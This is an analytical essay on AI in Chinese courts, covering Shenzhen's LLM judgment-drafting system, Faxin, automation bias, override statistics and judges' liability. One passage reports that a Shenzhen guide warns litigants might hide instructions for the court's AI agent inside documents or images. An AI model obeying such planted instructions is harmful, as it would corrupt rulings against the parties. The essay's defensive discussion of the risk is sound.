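Researchers disagree about whether this degree of control is a failure or a success of the smart court programme. Stern, Liebman and colleagues (2021) warn in *Automating Fairness* that automated monitoring could diminish judges' authority. They also warn that it could create new blind spots in the state's view of its own officials and citizens, since court data are incomplete and the algorithms often untested. For example, leaders who come to rely on Yibin's checklist may miss a dangerous dispute that matches none of its items.

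Papagianneas and Junius (2023) object in *Fairness and justice through automation in China’s smart courts* that this kind of criticism applies a liberal idea of fairness to a system that defines fairness differently. They count Stern and colleagues among the scholars who may have mistaken the reformers' aim for a side effect. They analysed the SPC's policy documents, court rules, development plans and accounts of model projects to find out what Chinese officials mean by fairness.

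In these texts, fair procedure mainly serves other ends, such as the Party's legitimacy, social stability and convenience for court users. Leninist doctrine holds that the Party alone can determine the common good. By that reasoning, a leader who corrects a politically harmful judgment makes the result fairer, as long as the leader follows the proper steps. Officials also distrust individual discretion, which they blame for corruption and uneven judgments. The report on a similar platform in Hebei province approvingly describes achieving fairness by "locking the judiciary in a systemic cage".

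The Yibin and Jiangxi courts presented supervision as the purpose of their platforms, which supports Papagianneas and Junius's view that this effect was intended, but an intended effect can still be harmful. Papagianneas and Junius do not assess whether smart courts are fair in practice, and they accept that judges and litigants may understand fairness differently from the officials who wrote the documents. In his own study of the two platforms, Papagianneas concludes that governments can use such technology to encroach on judicial authority, which is close to what Stern and colleagues feared.

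Another problem is that the official idea of fairness calls for both control and consistency, which can conflict. Suppose 60 workers in one city win their unpaid wages in full. In another city, 60 workers have an identical claim, but a court leader who fears that the factory will close sends the case to the adjudication committee, and the workers get half. Both courts may have followed the same supervision procedure and kept complete logs. Papagianneas and Junius find that the reformers care most about this procedural consistency, which the platforms can provide even when similar cases end differently.

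## Language models that draft the reasoning of judgments

On 28 June 2024, Shenzhen's courts launched a system built around a large language model, mainly to draft the part of a judgment that explains why one side wins. Monitoring platforms track a judgment through the court but don't help the judge write it.

Much of the independent information about the system comes from Liu Zhuang, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong who interviewed about twenty Shenzhen judges and developers in the second half of 2024. Liu described the system at length in an interview with the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026). Liu is not fully independent, however, having co-written *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (2026), a guide to AI agents in the justice system, in May 2026 for a group that included Shenzhen's intermediate court. Liu's doubts about the system are therefore stronger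 evidence than Liu's praise.

### How the Shenzhen system works

The intermediate court began the project in 2023 with a Chinese AI company. The court provided money and assigned 11 judges full time to make sure that each function suited the way judges work. According to a white paper from the Shenzhen courts, summarised in Southern Metropolis Daily's *从辅助办案到数智原生* (2026), 40 judges took part in development and over 300 in testing. The team split the courts' work into 85 procedures and looked for repetitive parts that a model could take over.

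The developers took one of the leading Chinese language models of the time and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on a narrower collection of texts. These included all current laws, administrative regulations and judicial interpretations, published judgments, the People's Court Case Database, legal scholarship, and answers from an internal website where court staff ask legal questions. According to Liu, the training text came to about two trillion Chinese characters at launch. The nearly 160 million decisions on China Judgments Online would have to average 12,500 characters each to reach that total, so much of it was presumably general text.

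Even after training, a model can cite articles of law that don't exist, because it writes by predicting likely words. The system therefore uses retrieval-augmented generation, which searches an official legal database for relevant provisions and adds their text to the model's instructions before the model writes. Judges can trace the legal material back to its source. The courts run the model on a network with no physical connection to the internet.

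The system reads the claim, the defence and the evidence, summarises the facts and identifies the disputed issues. It then proposes questions for the hearing, a feature the court considers most useful for inexperienced judges. After the judge reaches a provisional decision, the system drafts the reasons. In 2026 the courts added agents, which can plan a task and search the case file to answer a judge's question.

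In Newsgd's late-2024 report *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency*, Judge Fu Luqi described a complicated loan case in which the system pointed out inconsistencies in the agreements and interest rates. Fu asked the parties about them and resolved the long-running dispute in a single hearing. This is a favourable example from a judge speaking to state media, and it is weak evidence of how often the system helps. But it shows that the model can influence what a court finds out, as well as how it writes up the result.

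### Decide first, explain afterwards

In *How do judges use large language models?*, Liu and Li (2025) describe a three-step pattern. The judge makes an initial decision, the model generates reasons for it, and the judge revises those reasons into the final judgment.

Suppose a lender sues for 100,000 yuan. The borrower shows that she transferred 30,000 yuan to the lender and says this repaid part of the loan. The judge thinks the transfer paid off an older debt and provisionally awards the full 100,000. The model then writes several paragraphs explaining why the borrower owes the full amount, and the judge edits them.

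This formally meets Wu and Lin's proposal that judges form their own opinion before consulting the AI. But by then the model has already summarised the file and picked out the disputed issues. If its summary leaves out the 30,000 yuan transfer, the judge may decide the case without ever considering it. The judge can still read the whole file, but much of the time saving comes from not having to. According to the white paper, sorting through a file could once take a full day and now takes tens of minutes in some cases.

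Liu expects the three steps to stay the same for at least ten years, partly because AI can't yet weigh complicated evidence and partly because judges will remain responsible for the result. The technical reason seems weak, because in two years the Shenzhen system has gone from civil and commercial cases to all three main kinds of litigation, and from drafting text to planning its own searches. Liu also co-wrote a guide warning that agents could "hollow out" the core powers of judges, which would be of little concern if AI were certain to remain this limited. The legal reason is stronger, because courts can keep judges responsible however good the models become.

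Suzhou, a city near Shanghai, took what Yicai calls a mainly "element-based" approach. An element is a fact that matters in every case of a certain type, such as the principal, interest rate and due date of a loan. A template turns the elements into standard wording that makes up much of the judgment. Shanghai's tender specification for tools that help judges calls for a similar first step, in which software extracts the elements and the judge can correct them and look up the extraction rules.

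Templates make some mistakes easier to catch. A judge who sees "amount repaid: 0" can correct it to 30,000, but the same mistake might take up only half a sentence in a page of fluent reasoning. However, a template is little help in deciding which debt the transfer was for, which is what the lender and borrower disagree about. The difference between the cities is also one of emphasis, because Suzhou had permission to use generative AI for drafting by late 2023.

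### What the output figures count

The Shenzhen courts have published many figures, and the media have mostly repeated them. The 2025 figures appear in both the white paper and Zheng's *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*. The number of provinces in the national trial comes from 百姓关注's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026), a post by a provincial television channel.

| Date | Official figure | Reported by |
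|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 87,000 civil and commercial cases closed, 31% more than a year earlier | Newsgd |
| 2025 | 744 cases closed per judge, 249 more than in 2024 | Zheng |
| June 2026 | Over 600,000 cases assisted since launch | Yicai |
| 31 August 2026 | Over 700,000 cases assisted and 678,000 documents drafted since launch | Southern Metropolis Daily |
| September 2026 | Trials under way in 23 courts in 11 provinces | 百姓关注 |

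The rise from 495 to 744 cases per judge, about 50%, doesn't show that the courts as a whole handled 50% more cases or that each case went 50% faster. In the first three months after the launch, the number of civil and commercial cases closed rose by 31%, but the number per judge rose by 48.5%, which is possible only if the courts counted about 12% fewer judges than a year earlier.

The annual figures also imply a lower count of judges. Shenzhen's courts closed 773,828 cases in 2025, an average of 744 per judge, which implies about 1,040 judges, compared with the 1,173 in reports from 2024. Either Shenzhen had fewer judges or it changed whom it counted. If it had fewer, each judge did close more cases, but partly because there were fewer judges to share them.

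Courts elsewhere also closed more cases. The national total rose by 8.9% in 2025, according to the Supreme People's Court. The white paper credits several other changes in Shenzhen, including better case management, more specialised trial teams and efforts to motivate staff. The software may well account for a large part of Shenzhen's increase, but the published totals don't show how much.

What counts as an assisted case is also unclear. In late 2024 Newsgd reported that the courts had used the system in 95% of civil, commercial and administrative cases. But the white paper describes 700,000 cases as "deeply" assisted over 26 months, in which the courts must have closed well over a million cases of all kinds. The 95% may include cases in which the system did something minor, such as checking the filing. The 678,000 documents are not necessarily judgments, and the total doesn't show how much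 of the model's text judges kept.

### Whether quality held up

A judge who closes 744 cases a year closes about three every working day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves 2 hours and 40 minutes per case for reading, hearing, deciding and revising. Assistants do some of this work and many cases are simple, but the time per case is still down from about four hours in 2024.

The system could make up for much of that. Newsgd reported that it cut the time to prepare a document from an hour to less than five minutes. If that were true of a typical case, it would save 55 of the 80 minutes, and faster reading of the file might save the rest. If the five minutes include the judge's revision, the third of Liu and Li's steps is often little more than a quick look.

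The white paper reports two measures of quality, and both favour the system. The appeal rate fell by 48%, and the rate at which higher courts changed judgments or sent them back fell by 65%. These are the best figures available, since careless drafting on a large scale ought to increase both.

Part of the fall in appeals probably has nothing to do with AI. *2025年全国法院审结一审民商事案件653.6万件* (Feng, 2026) reported that the national appeal rate in civil and commercial cases fell by 19.5% in 2025, to 2.88%. If Shenzhen's 48% fall covers the same year and the same kinds of case, the national trend could explain about two fifths of it. But the newspaper's summary of the white paper doesn't give the starting rate, the kinds of case or the baseline year.

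The fall in reversals may also be smaller than it looks. If the court divides reversals by all its cases, much of the 65% fall comes from fewer people appealing. Suppose that, out of 10,000 cases, 1,000 were appealed and 100 ended in a reversal. Falls of 48% and 65% would leave 520 appeals and 35 reversals. The share of appeals that succeeded would then have dropped from 10% to 6.7%, which is still a good result but a fall of only a third.

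A more serious problem is that Shenzhen's district courts, which decide most cases first, use the same system as the intermediate court that hears the appeals. If the model overlooked the 30,000-yuan transfer in the district court's file, it might overlook it again on appeal. The appeal judges would then be less likely to reverse the judgment, and the error would appear in the statistics as a success. A losing party might also be less inclined to appeal against polished reasons, whether or not they are sound.

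The trial runs in other provinces could show more if the Supreme People's Court (SPC) chose the courts at random and compared their judgments with those of courts without the system. 百姓关注 says only that the results so far are "very good". In November 2026 the SPC consulted legislators, scholars and lawyers on new rules for AI-assisted trials, and they agreed that courts must put quality first and never pursue efficiency alone. One official proposed ethical tests before a system goes into use, monitoring while it runs and an objective evaluation afterwards, which would be far more informative than another count of assisted cases.

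### The "echo of bias"

Liu's main worry is that the model could strengthen a judge's error or prejudice. It always provides selected information and a well-organised argument for the judge's initial decision, and a judge who doesn't write the reasoning loses a chance to notice the mistake. Liu calls this the "echo of bias". A more capable model could make the problem worse, since it would still support whatever the judge decided.

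In the loan case, a judge explaining why the 30,000 yuan doesn't count might check the dates and realise that the borrower had settled the older debt months before the transfer. A model told to justify full repayment may instead write that the borrower "failed to prove" what the transfer was for. That sounds reasonable, and a judge with two more cases to finish that day may accept it.

The effect may not be large. Judges who have made up their minds can write one-sided reasons without help, and some already leave the first draft to an assistant, who is unlikely to argue with them. Reading someone else's argument can also reveal its weak points. The effect should therefore be measured against how judges actually worked before, when they did not always think a case through carefully by writing the first draft themselves.

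Liu and Li based the hypothesis on research in the behavioural sciences and tested it in an experiment with real judges, which produced "mixed evidence". Nobody has shown that it happens in actual cases, and Liu told Yicai in 2026 that it was still more of a researcher's concern than an established finding. Meanwhile, courts could take an easy precaution by having the system also draft the best reasons for the opposite result and show them to the judge before the judgment is final. In the loan case, that draft would begin with the transfer.

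### Invented citations and misread facts

Liu considers a more familiar risk, that the model will invent laws or cases, to be extremely low in Shenzhen. The system retrieves the text of the law before writing, and Liu adds that Chinese judgments can't cite earlier cases in their reasons, so the model mainly has to find the right article. Many judges who use the system told Liu that it hardly ever gets this wrong.

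The argument is convincing for statutes but goes too far on cases, since judges can discuss guiding cases and reference cases in their reasons. The Shenzhen system also searches for precedents and similar judgments, so it could describe one wrongly.

A model must also apply the article it finds. Sprick reports that on LawBench, a Chinese test of legal language models, the models did remarkably well at predicting sentences and calculating damages in criminal cases, but much worse at citing specific articles or applying them properly. Retrieval helps models cite articles, but it helps much less with applying them. It also can't correct a wrong fact, so a judgment could quote the law on loans perfectly and still order the borrower to pay 30,000 yuan too much.

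There is little public evidence on how often judges miss such errors. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice records a 2025 ruling in which the Xiamen Maritime Court dealt with a lawyer's use of AI in a civil case, but an AI error in a court's own judgment would be harder to trace. Once the judge has signed the text, a false statement from the model looks the same as one from the judge, and an appeal court can correct it without knowing where it came from. The shortage of known cases is therefore weak evidence that the drafts are accurate. The Shenzhen system logs its own analysis and the judge's actions, so the courts could probably measure how often judges find mistakes in its drafts.

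### The SPC's Faxin model

In November 2024, the SPC introduced a language model called Faxin. Caixin Global's *Legal Professionals See a Case for AI, but It's Not Ironclad* (2025) mentions the launch as a sign of how quickly AI was becoming part of legal institutions. According to Sprick, the training data come from four databases that the SPC controls: China Judgments Online, the People's Court Case Database, a legal reference service also called Faxin, and the internal website for staff questions. These data overlap heavily with Shenzhen's, so the two models may share some blind spots.

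The electronic publishing arm of the SPC's press manages the project. A language-processing laboratory at Tsinghua University developed the model with Modelbest, a company that grew out of Tsinghua. Modelbest's investors include Huawei, the city governments of Beijing and Shenzhen, and the state-owned liquor maker Kweichow Moutai.

Faxin's output has to meet political as well as legal requirements. National rules from 2023 require generative AI to uphold the "Socialist Core Values", the Party's official list of public virtues, and the SPC's 2022 opinions apply the same values to every stage of developing and using court AI. According to its marketing material, Faxin "steadfastly upholds a correct political orientation". The political requirements will make no difference in most loan disputes, but they could matter in a case about compensation for seized land, where one way of presenting the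 facts may be politically safer than another.

Sprick suspects that judges will find AI guidance especially attractive in sensitive cases because it lets them feel they share the responsibility. This is plausible for judges who already fear blame, but Sprick has no evidence yet that it happens.

It is unclear how well Faxin works, because Sprick could find neither an account of how the SPC tested it nor a LawBench score. Small academic projects have been more open. *ShiZhi* (2025) presents a model that drafts the court's view in criminal cases. The model has only half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The researchers trained it on over 110,000 cases, each pairing the facts with the court's reasons. It named the correct charge 86.48% of the time.

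*ShiZhi* also scored 70 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, a measure of how many words a draft shares with the original text. This is a poor test of legal reasoning. If the court wrote "the defendant did not return the money" and the model leaves out "not", six of the seven words still match. In a useful test of Faxin, lawyers would check whether its reasons fit the facts and the law, including in cases where the judge's initial decision was wrong.

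The SPC's own pilots make such results more important. In November 2026 it said only that the model behind its trials had Chinese intellectual property and was trained on laws and a large number of cases. It did not say whether the model was Faxin. The SPC has also built functions from the Shenzhen system into the national "one network" platform and plans to extend them gradually to the whole country. A weakness that now affects loan cases in Shenzhen could then appear in every province.

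## How judges use, ignore and adapt to the systems

Evidence of how Chinese judges use this software is thin and comes mainly from interviews, fieldwork and a few experiments. In the United States, Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) reports that more than 60% of the federal judges who responded to a survey had used at least one AI tool in their work. There appears to be no comparable public survey of Chinese judges.

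### Who uses the drafting system in Shenzhen

Liu Zhuang began interviewing about twenty Shenzhen judges and developers just after the drafting system launched. Liu told Yicai that quite a few judges were reluctant at first because learning a new way of working took a lot of effort. Most began to use the system often once they had tried it and found that it saved time. A senior judge who handles complicated company cases said that even someone who writes down all the facts can overlook a detail, but "AI doesn't forget". This may be too trusting, since the model's summary can still leave a fact out.

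Use also depended on the type of case. Some judges, especially those who specialise in small loans, stayed uninterested because their cases rarely need complicated reasoning. Others thought the system gave limited help with very complex cases, and one judge found it not useful enough for either very simple or very complex ones. Some judges with years of experience in company law disagreed, and had already used it to draft the reasons in many complicated company cases.

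The small-loan judges most likely lacked interest because the Shenzhen system mainly offers help with reasoning, while judges with hundreds of nearly identical cases want finished judgments from a template. Their lack of interest would otherwise be surprising, since The Diplomat reported in 2019 that automatic drafting was the AI tool judges needed most, and that some courts in Fujian province were trying it on batches of similar disputes, such as credit card debts.

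The Shenzhen interviews are the best evidence of selective use because some answers are unflattering and some judges contradict one another. But Liu doesn't say how many people gave each answer, and some of the twenty interviewees were developers. Shenzhen's judges also helped build the system, so judges elsewhere may find a similar one less useful.

One deputy court president told Liu that AI might make "the strong stronger", because judges who are good at using it would become faster relative to the others. If that has happened, an average like Shenzhen's 744 cases per judge hides a wide gap between skilled users and other judges.

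### Low use and quiet resistance

According to Papagianneas, Jiangxi's high court blamed the low use of its monitoring platform on a lack of diligence in local courts. But judges also have little reason to open a platform that mostly helps their superiors. Its low use is therefore weak evidence about how much judges use sentencing aids or tools that suggest similar cases, which are more useful to them.

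Xiao Kai and colleagues (2024), who work at a district court in Shanghai, write in *从经验理性到数字理性* that similar-case push platforms suffer from poor data, weak information processing, badly governed algorithms and difficulties in citing the results. They propose improving the data and the matching, and adding deviation warnings. If a court adds the warnings before it fixes the matching, judges who have sensibly learned to ignore bad matches will have to justify ignoring them.

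Public sources contain few examples of judges openly resisting the software. According to the Yibin court, many of its judges objected to supervision by court leaders, arguing that judges should try cases independently, and the court built its platform partly in response. Judges in Jiangxi were reluctant to contest reversals even when invited to do so on a platform.

Papagianneas adds that a judge in a fully paperless court can hardly avoid the management platform. But judges can still do only the minimum, such as clicking through a required step without reading the screen. Nobody has published a count of how often this happens.

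A judge who avoids the court's software may still use AI. Liu says that many judges, in China and abroad, privately use commercial models such as DeepSeek or ChatGPT for their work. Liu sees this as a reason to give judges a safer system inside the court. Because this use is private, a court's own usage figures could also miss some of it, though Liu doesn't estimate how much.

### "Multiple-choice justice" in Jiangsu

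Luo found that judges had much less freedom. In one court in Jiangsu, judges described the software that drafts their judgments as offering "multiple-choice justice". It could produce a whole judgment, from the facts to the verdict, using preset templates, and left judges little room to add their own views before the text was final. Luo also reports that judges start from the outcome the software recommends and then look for past cases to support it. This practice and the duty to justify departures to court leaders give the recommended outcome a considerable advantage.

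Liu and Li describe the opposite pattern in Shenzhen, where the judge decides first and the model supplies the reasons. Both accounts may be accurate, since the cities use different systems and a program that proposes a verdict encourages a different way of working from one that runs after the judge has decided.

The difference could also come from what judges were willing to say. National policy requires the judge to make the decision, so a Shenzhen judge has a good reason to tell a researcher that he or she decided first. A Jiangsu judge gains nothing officially by complaining about templates, which makes the complaint somewhat more believable. Luo's published summary is good evidence that this kind of deference exists but poor evidence of how common it is, because it omits the number of interviews and how Luo chose the judges.

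The Supreme People's Court (SPC) seems to think the danger is realistic. Its president warned in March 2026 against relying too much on AI, according to Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026).

Some judges may follow a recommendation because it protects them, even when they don't believe it. Based on their fieldwork in Shanghai, Wu and Lin warn that the 206 system lets prosecutors and judges blame the algorithm or its developer when a sentence turns out to be wrong. They don't report how often anyone has done this. Defensive use is also hard to observe, because the record looks the same whether a judge agreed with the software or followed it for protection.

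### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A judge may follow a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because the software gave no warning. The second mistake is easy to overlook in courts with deviation warnings, where a judge may take the absence of an alert as a sign that the draft is sound.

In *人工智能司法应用须守住人本底线*, Chen Bing and Xu Qidi (2026), who study law at Nankai University, argue that a proposed sentencing range, a ranked list of cases or a risk alert can look so authoritative that judges check less carefully. They add that the order of the results affects what a judge notices first. Their article is a commentary and contains no measurements, but their argument is consistent with the experience of the prosecutors in Shanghai who struggled to depart from a number on the screen.

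The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people distrust software too readily, often after seeing it make a mistake. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of how people respond to wrong algorithmic scores, cites earlier findings that users rely less on a tool after seeing it repeat the same error, and that giving them some control over it helps restore their trust. If most of a court's alerts are false, its judges will therefore probably stop believing them.

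Research from other countries, mostly the United States, gives some reason to doubt that judges defer blindly to software. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews studies of software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear in court, and concludes that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance. In the first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, judges who saw the software's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who didn't see them. In a Virginia study, the software's influence on sentences faded over time.

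This is reassuring about judges' psychology but less so about Chinese courts, because the American judges could normally depart from the score without persuading a superior. In Luo's account, a Chinese judge may completely distrust an alert and still comply because an argument with a court leader isn't worth the trouble. Training judges to be more sceptical would do little in that case, since the judge already distrusts the alert.

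### Experiments with similar cases

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process*, tested whether the cases in a list of search results can change the sentence a user chooses. They recruited 94 people with postgraduate training in criminal law, most of whom had passed China's national judicial exam, and excluded five who finished too quickly. Each participant received the facts of four real cases, the relevant law and a list of six past cases, then chose a sentence.

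The researchers varied the lists at random. The lighter list had three past cases with light sentences and three with moderate ones, the harsher list had three moderate and three harsh, and the mixed list had two of each. The facts of the case to be decided stayed the same.

| Offence | Average sentence with lighter list (months) | With mixed list | With harsher list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 6.7 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
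| Robbery | 32.9 | 37.1 | 49.6 |
| Rape | 30.5 | 34.0 | 38.7 |
| Murder | 136.5 | 135.1 | 161.5 |

The harsher list added 12.5 months, or about a third, to robbery sentences compared with the mixed list. It added about 14% for rape and 20% for murder. All three increases were statistically significant, while the lighter list made no significant difference to any of the four. Six of the study's 12 comparisons were significant, when luck alone could easily have produced one.

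The injury case shows that a harsher list can also have the unexpected effect of making an ordinary offence look mild. Ten participants chose detention or supervision, which are milder than prison. Six of them had seen the harsher list, four the mixed list and none the lighter one. In interviews, all ten said that the past cases had influenced them, and some explained that this defendant's conduct looked much less serious by comparison.

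The experiment shows that the choice of cases matters, but it doesn't show automation bias. Judges are supposed to consider similar cases, and the researchers did not test whether participants would have trusted a list less if it had come from a human colleague. The participants also lacked practical experience, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and had no careers or superiors to worry about.

*The Foundations of Judicial Diffusion in China* tested Chinese judges and found that citing a case from another court at the same level substantially changed how they interpreted a vague legal standard. It did not lead them to give shorter sentences, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that lighter cases had little effect. In an additional study, the influence of past decisions on judges was indistinguishable from their influence on law students, which makes the use of students in experiments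 less of a problem.

Wang and colleagues also cite *Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2019) as evidence that some judges rely heavily on past cases, although most judges in earlier surveys had said such cases played only a marginal role. This is a reason to be cautious about all the interviews, since even honest judges may be just as poor at describing how much the software affects them.

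None of these experiments tested a sentencing aid or a deviation warning, though Liu and Li did test judges with drafts from a language model, with mixed results. No published study appears to compare Chinese courts before and after they introduced recommendations or warnings, with other courts as a control. Shenzhen's before-and-after figures lack such a control.

### What an alert costs the judge

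Without such studies, judges' incentives are the best clue to how they respond to warnings. Suppose the thief who stole 8,000 yuan deserves the full 60% reduction for pleading guilty and returning the money, so the judge drafts a sentence of 6 months. Similar thieves got 8.4 months on average, with a standard deviation of one month. The draft scores −2.4 and triggers an alert, even though it follows the guidelines.

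Moving the sentence closer to the average takes a minute. Keeping it means writing an explanation and persuading a court leader, which might take two hours. That is three quarters of the time a Shenzhen judge has for an entire case. The judge must also consider the risk that a higher court will change the unusual sentence, since reversals count against the court in evaluations:

extra cost of departing = time to explain + (reversal risk if departing − reversal risk if following) × cost of a reversal

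Suppose the risk of reversal is 10% for the unusual sentence and 2% for the usual one, and a reversal causes the judge as much trouble as 20 hours of work. The unusual sentence then burdens the judge with the equivalent of 2 + (0.10 − 0.02) × 20 = 3.6 extra hours of work. These numbers are invented, but the comparison would come out the same way with many others. If the judge gives in, the thief spends another 2.4 months in prison, which the judge would take into account only as a matter of conscience.

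Small demands on a judge's time also add up. At the hypothetical error rates used earlier for deviation warnings, a Shenzhen judge would get 68 alerts a year, about 58 of them false. Contesting each false alert for two hours would take 116 hours, or more than 14 working days. Even a conscientious judge would probably contest only the worst ones.

Lifelong responsibility for judgments should discourage judges from deferring to the systems, because a judge who follows a wrong recommendation is still responsible for the result. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* notes that making people accountable to others has been found to reduce automation bias. But an unusual sentence attracts attention immediately, even if it is right, while a wrong sentence that matches hundreds of others is unlikely to. If judges expect to answer only for sentences that get noticed, they may be more careful to avoid unusual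 sentences than wrong ones.

Judges may take even mild encouragement to follow a system as an instruction. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a study of American judges who use a risk score, found that the judges officially kept full discretion. Their trainers had told them only that nobody could evaluate the tool if they never followed it, but one judge took this as a stronger direction to follow the recommendations. A Chinese judge who must explain each departure from a system's recommendations to a superior has much more reason to treat them as instructions.

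The design of the warning can change these incentives. Shanghai's planned system would let a judge mark an alert as unhelpful without a leader's agreement, which would save most of the two hours but not remove the fear of reversal. A court could also require a short reason whenever a judge changes a sentence after an alert. Changing the sentence would then take about as much work as keeping it, and the court would learn whether judges had found a mistake or just wanted to clear the alert.

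### Why a low override rate proves little

An override is a human official's decision to depart from the software's recommendation. A low override rate can come from excellent software or from judges who rarely challenge bad software, so it doesn't prove that the software is accurate, though a court might present it that way. In each of the two hypothetical courts below, judges override 10 of 1,000 recommendations. The example assumes that overriding a wrong recommendation corrects it and that overriding a right one creates an error.

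| | Good software, attentive judges | Poor software, deferential judges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong ones that judges override | 8 | 5 |
| Right ones that judges override | 2 | 5 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong results at the end | 4 | 100 |

The second court makes 25 times as many mistakes, but its override rate is the same. The rate can also be low because the software doesn't change what judges decide. Benjamin Liebman, a Columbia law professor and one of Stern's co-authors, told Wang in *Transparency, AI, and the Future of Chinese Courts* that judges already know what the sentence should be in many criminal cases. If a judge would have given a drunk driver two months anyway, a recommendation of two months counts as accepted even if the judge never read it.

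Judges can lower the rate further by adapting before an alert appears. A judge who expects a 6-month sentence to trigger an alert may draft a 7-month sentence from the start, so the system has nothing to record.

A high override rate wouldn't show whether judges oversee the systems well either. *Man and machine* describes an American study of 62 judges in which some made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it, partly because they used relevant facts it did not have. Others did worse, for example by jailing defendants because they had an out-of-state address, which was a poor predictor of whether they would reoffend or miss a court date. Someone has to check both the overrides and a sample of the accepted recommendations to see whether they were right. Liebman said in the same interview, before courts had language models, that nobody in China was yet asking how to check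 whether an algorithm was correct.

A military experiment offers a better way to measure deference. Kahn (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy to identify a target, gave them advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answer. A court could do the same with closed cases, so no defendant would be at risk. Judges would write down a sentence, see a recommendation that was sometimes deliberately wrong, and then keep or change their own sentence. If half of them also had to justify any departure from the recommendation to a court leader, comparing the two groups would show how much of their deference came from the software and how much from the court.

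## Who answers for a wrong decision

Official policy treats a judgment as the judge's own, even if the judge simply accepted what the software proposed. The Supreme People's Court (SPC) applied this principle to AI in its opinions of December 2022, and its president repeated it to the national legislature in March 2026. The penalties come from the judicial responsibility system rather than from either text. The SPC set out that system in 2015, before the smart court programme began, and it holds judges responsible for their cases for life.

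### What the 2022 opinions require

The main rule is in Article 5 of the Supreme People's Court's opinions, which bars AI from replacing the judge in deciding a case, however far the technology advances. AI output may serve only as a reference, and whoever decides the case is responsible for the decision. Users may decline AI help or stop using it at any time.

The same article lets court leaders use AI output as a reference when they supervise other judges' cases. So a leader can act on an alert about a judge's decision, even though the article protects that decision from the software.

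Article 6 requires courts to be able to explain, test and verify how a system collects data and reaches its suggestions, and to submit the system for review, evaluation and filing. They must also describe its performance and limits in plain terms when they put it into use. Article 20 adds ethical reviews and security assessments, through bodies such as a judicial AI ethics committee.

Article 6 does not make clear who should carry out the review it requires. The Chinese text assigns it to the "relevant responsible parties", which could include the court that bought the system. The official English translation, *The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Supreme People's Court, 2022), translates this as "relevant authoritative entities", which sounds more like an outside regulator. Neither version sets a deadline for the review or a consequence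 for a system that fails it or is never reviewed.

Only the rule on the judge's responsibility has real force, because judges can already be punished under separate rules. The right to decline AI is probably the weakest. On some of the platforms Luo studied, judges who departed from the usual outcome had to justify it to a court leader, and the opinions give them nobody to complain to.

### Rules since 2022

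In its only sentence on AI-assisted trials, the Supreme People's Court's March 2026 report says that courts should develop such systems steadily and prudently and keep them in an auxiliary role, and that only a judge can bear judicial responsibility. Similarly, the report says that a drunk driver who switches on driver assistance is still criminally liable.

That sentence states a policy but does not specify what a judge must check before signing. Li Bin, a partner at a Beijing law firm, wants detailed guidelines on the use of AI in trials, according to Caixin Global. In November 2026 the SPC was still consulting on such rules.

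The May 2026 Shenzhen guide to AI agents is the most detailed text so far. It forbids courts from letting an agent decide a case, and it tells developers to block requests for a "one-click" conclusion. A person must confirm each key decision, and the system must log everything the agent does. The guide also covers the risk, easy for a judge to miss, that a litigant might hide instructions to the agent in a document or an image. A party to the case could then cause an error even if the software's legal knowledge is sound.

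Unusually, the guide also makes someone other than the judge responsible for the software's quality. The court's technology and trial management departments are jointly responsible for testing each tool before an agent may use it and retesting it at intervals. But the guide describes itself as a reference and has no penalties. It also bans agents from making "judgment suggestions", and if courts applied that ban to sentencing aids, it would rule out much of what Shanghai's 206 system does.

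The SPC's guidelines of September 2026 tell judges how to decide lawsuits about deepfakes, cloned voices, price discrimination by algorithm and false information from chatbots, as Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) explains. A company that provides an AI service can be liable if it ignores a notice that its system has produced harmful content, and so can a user who deliberately gets the system to produce it. The guidelines do not cover the courts' own AI, for which the SPC has published no comparable division of liability between the provider and the user.

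### What lifelong responsibility covers

The slogan of the 2015 reform was that those who hear a case should decide it and those who decide it should answer for it. The Supreme People's Court's opinions from that year base liability on both the judge's conduct and state of mind. They also protect judges from being held liable without legal grounds and proper procedure.

China Justice Observer's *How Judicial Discipline Works in China* (2018) gives two main grounds for holding a judge liable. One is a deliberate violation, such as taking a bribe, destroying evidence or ignoring the panel's decision. The other is a wrong judgment, but only if it results from gross negligence and has serious consequences. Courts normally treat a final judgment as wrong in this sense only after a retrial has overturned it.

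Even then, the judge is not liable in seven situations, including a reasonable reading of the law, a reasonable view of the evidence, new evidence and a later change in the law. Software errors are not among the seven. A judge who followed a bad recommendation would have to argue that the resulting decision was reasonable, or that accepting the recommendation was less than gross negligence.

Under the 2021 procedure that China Justice Observer summarises, a judge's own court investigates complaints against the judge and decides the penalty. The court's supervision department looks into a complaint with the court president's approval. The president can then send the case to a judicial disciplinary committee, which for local judges sits at the provincial high court. The committee holds a hearing and can issue an opinion on whether the judge broke the rules only if more than two thirds of all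 its members vote for it. The judge's court then chooses the penalty, from a warning to dismissal, and the judge can appeal to a higher court.

A convicted person can't complain to the committee directly. According to China Justice Observer's *Operation of China's Judicial Disciplinary Committee* (2021), complaints must go to the court where the judge works. It also reports that seven of the 19 members of Guangdong's committee were leaders recommended by bodies such as the provincial political-legal committee and the high court. An opinion would need 13 votes, so those seven could block one if they voted together.

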